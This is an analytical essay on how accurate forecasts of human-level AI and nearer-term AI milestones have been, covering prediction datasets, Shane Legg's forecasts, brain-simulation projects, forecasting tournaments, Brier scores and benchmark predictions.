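Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called MIRI, searched the literature systematically and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. This is a better sample than famous quotations, because people remember the silliest ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI.

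Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the middle of the range if the predictor gave one, or the year by which the predictor gave a 50% chance. He had to use judgement about phrases such as "within thirty years". Someone who writes that in 2000 might mean 2030, or might mean any time up to then, in which case the middle of the range is 2015.

The most common forecast was that AI was about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of them (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and they rejected the theory because only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

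Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', or from 15 older predictions that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached their date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An expert who gave an argument instead of an intuition therefore counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what his coding meant. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

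Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's line of work. The table combines his percentages with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which cover only predictions made since 2000.

| Predictor | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
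| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ a great deal, but they are tiny. The medians for futurists and for "others" are each based on six people. The table also doesn't show which group is right. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more, or they may have entered the field because they already thought AGI was close.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more careful version of the collection. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing ones, which left 65. Public statements in this set gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, as one would expect if people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. The set is also quite narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI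 scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 that included Shane Legg.

### Why nobody has been right yet

Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed has failed, so the success rate so far would be zero even if the forecasters were excellent. In AI Impacts' version of the collection, half of the predictions can't fail before 2037, because they give that year or a later one as the date by which AI will probably exist. The collection can show that particular people were too early, but not how good the forecasts are as a group.

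For the same reason, comparing failed predictions with all predictions is misleading. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives an imaginary example similar to this one. In 1980, 1990 and 2000, three new people predict when AI will arrive, and each time one says in ten years, one says twenty and one says thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year predictions, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. So even if people predict the same way in every decade, the failed predictions should have shorter timelines on average than the full set. Armstrong and Sotala found that the timelines were about the same, which suggests, if anything, that recent predictors behave differently from earlier ones.

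AI Impacts also found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. The exceptions are six predictions made before 1980, which all gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If those six people had been no more optimistic than later forecasters, the chance of all six falling below the median would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6%, so they probably were unusually optimistic.

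So the joke that AI is always twenty years away has some truth in it, but repeating the same forecast can be reasonable. If AI had the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year, an honest forecaster in 1980, 2000 or 2020 would have given even odds of its arriving within twenty years. It would be more worrying if people repeated the number because it feels safe. Muehlhauser suggests that when people have no idea how long a technology will take, anything under ten years seems too soon to them and anything over fifty seems overconfident.

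### Scoring Legg

Legg made several smaller predictions along with his date, and most of them have come due. The easiest to check is about computing power. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, written when the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, he expected the record to reach about 10^18 by 2020. These speeds are measured by LINPACK, a standard test in which the machine solves a huge set of equations. The record in November 2020 was 4.4 × 10^17, and Frontier passed 10^18 in May 2022. Legg had predicted growth of nearly 600 times, and his figure was too high by a factor of 2.3 and reached less than two years late, which is very good for a forecast made so far ahead.

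He also expected 10^20 operations a second before 2030. That looks unlikely on LINPACK, where the record was 1.8 × 10^18 in November 2025. But AI companies train their models with less precise arithmetic than LINPACK requires. By 2024 one cluster had 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which could in theory do about 10^20 of these less precise operations a second.

His predictions about neuroscience had mixed results. He expected scientists to work out within a year or so which version of temporal difference learning the brain uses, but they still haven't. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues published experiments on dopamine that they thought contradicted the whole theory. He correctly predicted that research on the cortex would be of little use to AI for at least five years. Deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 didn't depend on any new discovery about the cortex.

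Legg's most important guess was that generative models would fill the cortex's role by about 2019. The best-known model of that year, OpenAI's GPT-2, could continue a paragraph plausibly but soon became incoherent. That fell far short, so he was too early. He also named the wrong methods, because deep belief networks and the others on his list have played little part in later models. But he was right about the kind of system. LLMs are generative models, and they do far more of what the cortex does than any earlier program did. Whether they now fill its role is a matter of opinion, because Legg didn't say how anyone could tell before an AGI exists. They still don't learn lasting skills while they work, which the cortex does all the time.

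At the end of 2011, Legg added a prediction that is easier to test. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, separate programs had learned each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them.

DeepMind came close in May 2022 with Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It was trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of them. But Gato couldn't process sound, and it usually needed extra training on examples of a new task to do it well. It had also learned largely by copying other programs, each trained for its own task. On a generous reading, the proto-AGI arrived two and a half years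 late. A stricter reading that also requires hearing would probably put the date around 2025, when Google DeepMind was controlling robots with a version of Gemini, a model that takes in sound, pictures and text.

Around the same time, Legg told an interviewer that he would think human-level AI was getting close if a machine learned to play a very wide range of games from what it saw and carried its understanding from one game to another. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly meet that description, but those games are small, and the model carries over little understanding because it has to relearn even a game it has already played.

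In 2009 Legg also predicted that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. People now deny that it has arrived, but they would do so whether or not it had, so their denials are not evidence for or against his prediction.

### Updating the date

Legg's main forecast hasn't failed. The log-normal curve he described in 2011 put 50.5% of the probability before the start of 2027, and an event with a 50.5% chance often doesn't happen. But if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, that half of the curve is gone, and somebody who still trusts the rest should scale it up to 100%. For a wait of t years from the start of 2012, with F(t) the original chance of arrival by then, the new chance is

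(F(t) − F(15)) / (1 − F(15)).

This reaches 50% when F(t) is 0.505 + 0.495/2, or about 0.75. On Legg's curve that happens after 19.2 years, early in 2031.

His other 2011 forecast, a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050, needs a larger revision.

| Forecast of 2011 | Original 50% date | 50% date if no AGI by end of 2026 | Original 90% date | New 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 2027 | 2031 | 2036 | 2039 |
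| Interview answers | 2028 | 2036 | 2050 | 2059 |

The medians of the two forecasts were almost the same at first and now differ by five years. Legg's interview answers put much more probability on late dates, and only those dates are still possible. Forecasters therefore need the whole distribution, not just the median, to judge how much another year without human-level AI should change their estimates.

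This update ignores everything that has happened since 2011 except that AGI hasn't arrived. Legg has seen the other evidence, and it seems to have made him more optimistic. The Decoder reports that in a December 2025 interview he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. His old curve, updated to the same month, gives 36% by the end of 2028. Moving from 36% to 50% requires evidence about 1.8 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The progress of LLMs could easily be evidence that strong.

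The comparison depends on what he was forecasting in 2009, which he called "roughly human level AGI" without defining it closely. If he meant what he now calls minimal AGI, he now expects it sooner than he did in 2009. If he meant full AGI, which he expects three to six years after minimal AGI, his current view implies a date around 2031 to 2034, about the same as his 2009 forecast or slightly later.

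### Projects to copy the cortex

In July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that scientists could build a human brain within ten years, by which he meant a detailed computer simulation. He already led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was working towards one, but he had not produced it by 2019. In a major result published in 2015, his team simulated about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

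Money wasn't the main obstacle, since in 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and Markram soon lost control of it. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced detailed brain atlases, brain-inspired computers and a shared research platform, but no simulated human brain. Researchers elsewhere have since run larger simulations, including a 2025 simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, by an American and Japanese team. That simulation only reproduces neural activity, and researchers might run a simulation perfectly and still be unable to explain how the cortex learns.

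Researchers in MICrONS, a $100 million programme that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2016, promised to map a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and use what they found to transform machine learning. They delivered the map, releasing the data in 2021 and publishing the main papers in 2025. The papers describe more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections, along with recordings of some 75,000 neurons made while the mouse watched videos.

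The benefit to AI has been small. One MICrONS team found that an image classifier performed better on noisy pictures when trained to represent images somewhat as a mouse's cortex does. But none of the main methods behind today's leading models came from the programme, which gained more from AI than it contributed, since its researchers relied on deep learning to trace the neurons in their images. Legg had doubted in 2009 that wiring diagrams would explain much on their own, and a map of connections at one moment doesn't show how experience changes them.

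Numenta, which Hawkins started in 2005, is harder to grade because its goals have been less definite. An early product looked for unusual behaviour in computer servers, and the company later sold software that ran ordinary neural networks more efficiently. Hawkins did make a testable claim in 2019, when he said that the rest of his work on the cortex was no longer a big mystery. Seven years later, most neuroscientists still haven't accepted his theory, and nobody has used it to build anything close to a general intelligence. Any date based on the claim that we must first understand how the cortex learns depends on predictions like his and Markram's, which have a much worse record than Legg's predictions about computers.

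Vicarious came closest to gaining a practical advantage from ideas about the cortex. Dileep George, a co-founder of Numenta, left to start the company with Scott Phoenix in 2010, and they said they wanted to reproduce the neocortex in computer code. In 2017 they published a vision system, based partly on findings about the visual cortex, that could read the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. It solved about two-thirds of one common type of these tests and needed far fewer training examples than ordinary deep networks. This was evidence that understanding the cortex helps in building AI, but only on a narrow task. The company turned to industrial robots, and in 2022 Alphabet, Google's parent, bought it for about $100 million and George went to DeepMind.

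## How accurate are forecasters on questions that have been settled?

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI until it arrives, but many people who make such forecasts have also answered questions about AI with closer deadlines. Models have mostly passed difficult tests sooner than these forecasters expected. But some of the best-known forecasts about driverless cars and job losses gave dates that were much too early.

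### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between her forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose a forecaster made these four predictions for one year.

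| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a certain coding test | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A model wins a mathematics medal | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A company's AI revenue doubles | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A household robot goes on sale | 20% | No | 0.04 |

Her Brier score is 0.125, and the revenue forecast accounts for most of it. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. They would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the four events happened, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which two would happen.

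Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because anyone can get close to 0 by giving a 2% chance to a series of very unlikely events. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports a score of 0.146 for the Metaculus community on the first questions to come due in a 2019 tournament about AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the same figure for the combined forecasts of superforecasters in earlier tournaments. This match doesn't show that the two groups are equally skilled, because they answered different questions and some tournaments use a version of the formula that doubles the score.

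### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when 32 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years later. He used the probabilities the researchers had given for the tasks being feasible within five and a half years, to allow for the extra year in the definition.

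By his count, they had expected about nine of the tasks to happen, and ten did. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29). So they weren't far too optimistic or pessimistic overall.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.215, almost as well as they did, though nobody knew that share in 2016. Their ordering of the tasks still had some value, because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsens the score to about 0.27 on average.

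Six tasks, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions, account for about 70% of the total error. Levermore counted the forecast for each as only 10%, which exaggerates the errors, because he rounded forecasts down to the nearest probability the researchers had stated. For Python code, the researchers gave a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten. A straight line between those points gives about 24% at five and a half years, but he used 10%. Even so, he thought AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

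Some of his verdicts are debatable, and he was 90% confident only that between 7 and 15 of the tasks had been achieved. He also scored only the responses of people whom AI Impacts had asked to answer in years, the format that often produces earlier dates.

The task forecasts need to be scored again, because the median researcher had given 15 of the 32 tasks even odds of being feasible by 2026. At least one other task became feasible much earlier than forecast. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.

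The task forecasts from 2022 and 2023 are mostly not due yet. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so many of those dates fall in the late 2020s and early 2030s. The forecasts will also be hard to score, because AI Impacts kept every task from 2016, including those that Levermore considered done, and asked how many years each would take. A late answer could come from a poor forecast, or from a respondent who didn't know or didn't agree that AI could already do the task.

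### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

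| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities give the experts a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. But the four results aren't independent. LLMs improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to get all four wrong.

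In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, and a Google model scored 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the results of his experiment fell in the far tail of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought likely. Google announced its score just as the 2022 tournament was starting, but despite this warning, most participants' forecasts were still too low.

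Although the participants underestimated progress in AI, they overestimated progress in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less in 2024 than it did. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

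### One year ahead

Forecasters did better when they looked only a year ahead. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Best score at the start, counting OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
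| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, breaking into software | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right. The biggest miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

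SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which the forecasters predicted too high a score, and flaws in the test may partly explain why. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that at least 82 of the test's 500 problems had checks that reject correct solutions. A model would therefore struggle to score much above 84% by solving problems properly.

These forecasters weren't typical of AI researchers. AI Digest found them mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They may have done well partly because they expected rapid progress in a year when progress was rapid.

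The experts on the LEAP panel were much more cautious when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them at the end of 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

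That is less dramatic than it looks, because 33% was five problems out of 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The benchmark's organisers also change the problems regularly, so GPT-5.2 may have had an easier set. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different ones between them, so together they could already solve 20%. The experts' forecasts were still too low, since the institute says the official answer for 2026 will be at least 33%, but a test this small can't show how much they underestimated AI.

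### Forecasts that came too early

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusual in having enough numbers to grade. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of real progress equals about eight months in the scenario.

The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The Project averaged its grades by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Weighting each prediction equally would have produced a higher grade of 75%.

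In August 2026 the Project graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, and Kokotajlo uses 75%. This time the Project left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and some predictions about computing power, so the higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up. The scenario's biggest error was about public opinion, where a survey measure of AI's prominence hadn't moved as predicted. China's government also hadn't merged the country's AI projects into one, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

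Authors who grade their own scenario have a reason to be generous, but whether progress runs at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace makes little difference to nearby dates. An event the scenario places 20 months after publication would come after 27 months at 75% of the pace and 31 months at 65%. The scenario was also faster than some of its authors expected. It has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, but Lifland's median forecast was 2030.

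*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades another forecast of fast progress, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It says he was wrong to predict that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. His prediction of AGI by 2027 is not yet settled.

The least accurate forecasts were about driving and jobs. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using a handful of cars with an employee in the front seat of each. Even Waymo, the leading American company, had only about 2,500 driverless taxis late that year.

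Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Programs can now match radiologists at finding some diseases on a scan, so he was partly right about that task. But his conclusion was about the whole job, and radiologists also plan examinations, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

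### Does any of this help to date HLMI?

One argument is that a forecaster who expects HLMI late because she thinks AI improves slowly should change her mind when AI improves quickly, and that she should give more weight to the people who predicted this.

The 2022 tournament gives an idea of how much difference this makes. Participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%, so a reader who trusted the groups equally would say 5%. The experts had given the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If that makes the reader trust them 3.7 times as much about AGI, her estimate rises to 7.3%. The other three tests could bring it closer to 9% but not above, because it is a weighted average of the two groups' estimates. To go higher, she would have to decide that both groups underestimated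 progress toward AGI, as they did progress on the tests.

The main objection is that AI passes tests much sooner than it can do the jobs they are supposed to represent. Test designers need problems with clear answers, and companies train their models to do well on the tests. As Epoch AI points out, RE-Bench gives a model a well-defined research problem with quick feedback, while a real AI laboratory has millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. The tests also contain mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of several widely used tests that found between 2% and 42% of the questions in each were invalid.

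Two forecasters can therefore agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take several decades, partly because he thinks test scores are a poor guide to how close it is. If a model scores 95% on some new test next year, he can accept the result without changing his forecast.

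Patel sums up the pattern by saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue doesn't fit this view well. AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the models more useful than even these enthusiasts expected. But a company may pay for a model that helps its staff even if the model can't replace any of them, so revenue doesn't directly measure progress towards HLMI either.

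Nobody has built a machine that could do a radiologist's whole job, which counts against an early date for HLMI. Radiologists' continued employment doesn't prove the case for a later date, because HLMI doesn't depend on whether hospitals use such machines.

There is little direct evidence on whether people who forecast test scores accurately also forecast the date of HLMI accurately. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's small advantage could easily be chance. But 90% of participants expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey included very few people who expected it much later.

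In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This is only indirect evidence, because those forecasts were about risks rather than dates, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

Respondents to the 2016 survey were reasonably accurate about the 32 tasks, but their dates for HLMI and the full automation of labour were 75 years apart. At least one of those dates must be badly wrong, so their accuracy on the tasks can't be a good reason to trust either date.

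The repeated underestimates are still a good reason to doubt a late forecast that relied on slow progress in tests, but a much weaker reason to choose any particular early date. More questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030, when the institute plans to check whether people who were right over five to eight years hold different views about the longer term.

### Who has done best, and on what

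Simple rules have been hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, the institute compared participants' forecasts with two rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that each recent trend would continue. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either rule, though they did far better than members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. The questions somewhat favored the rules, because many were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

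The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* found that the site's combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines on 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical questions about AI.

Brundage's record fits the same pattern. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a vague sense that a field was "hot".

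Forecasts based on past trends fail when the growth rate changes. Many of AI Digest's forecasters assumed that AI revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew 4.8-fold. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure would have produced only about $19 billion.

Predictions without probabilities are harder to learn from. Benaich's State of AI Report has graded 69 of its yearly predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the predictions had no probabilities, readers can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is excellent for a list of long shots or poor for a list of near-certainties.

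Experts have predicted AI test scores more accurately than superforecasters have, although the 2022 comparison covers only four questions and both groups' forecasts were too low. The most accurate forecasts were those AI Digest's participants made one year ahead for tests with a run of recent scores. The same people were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion, where they had less good data to extrapolate from.
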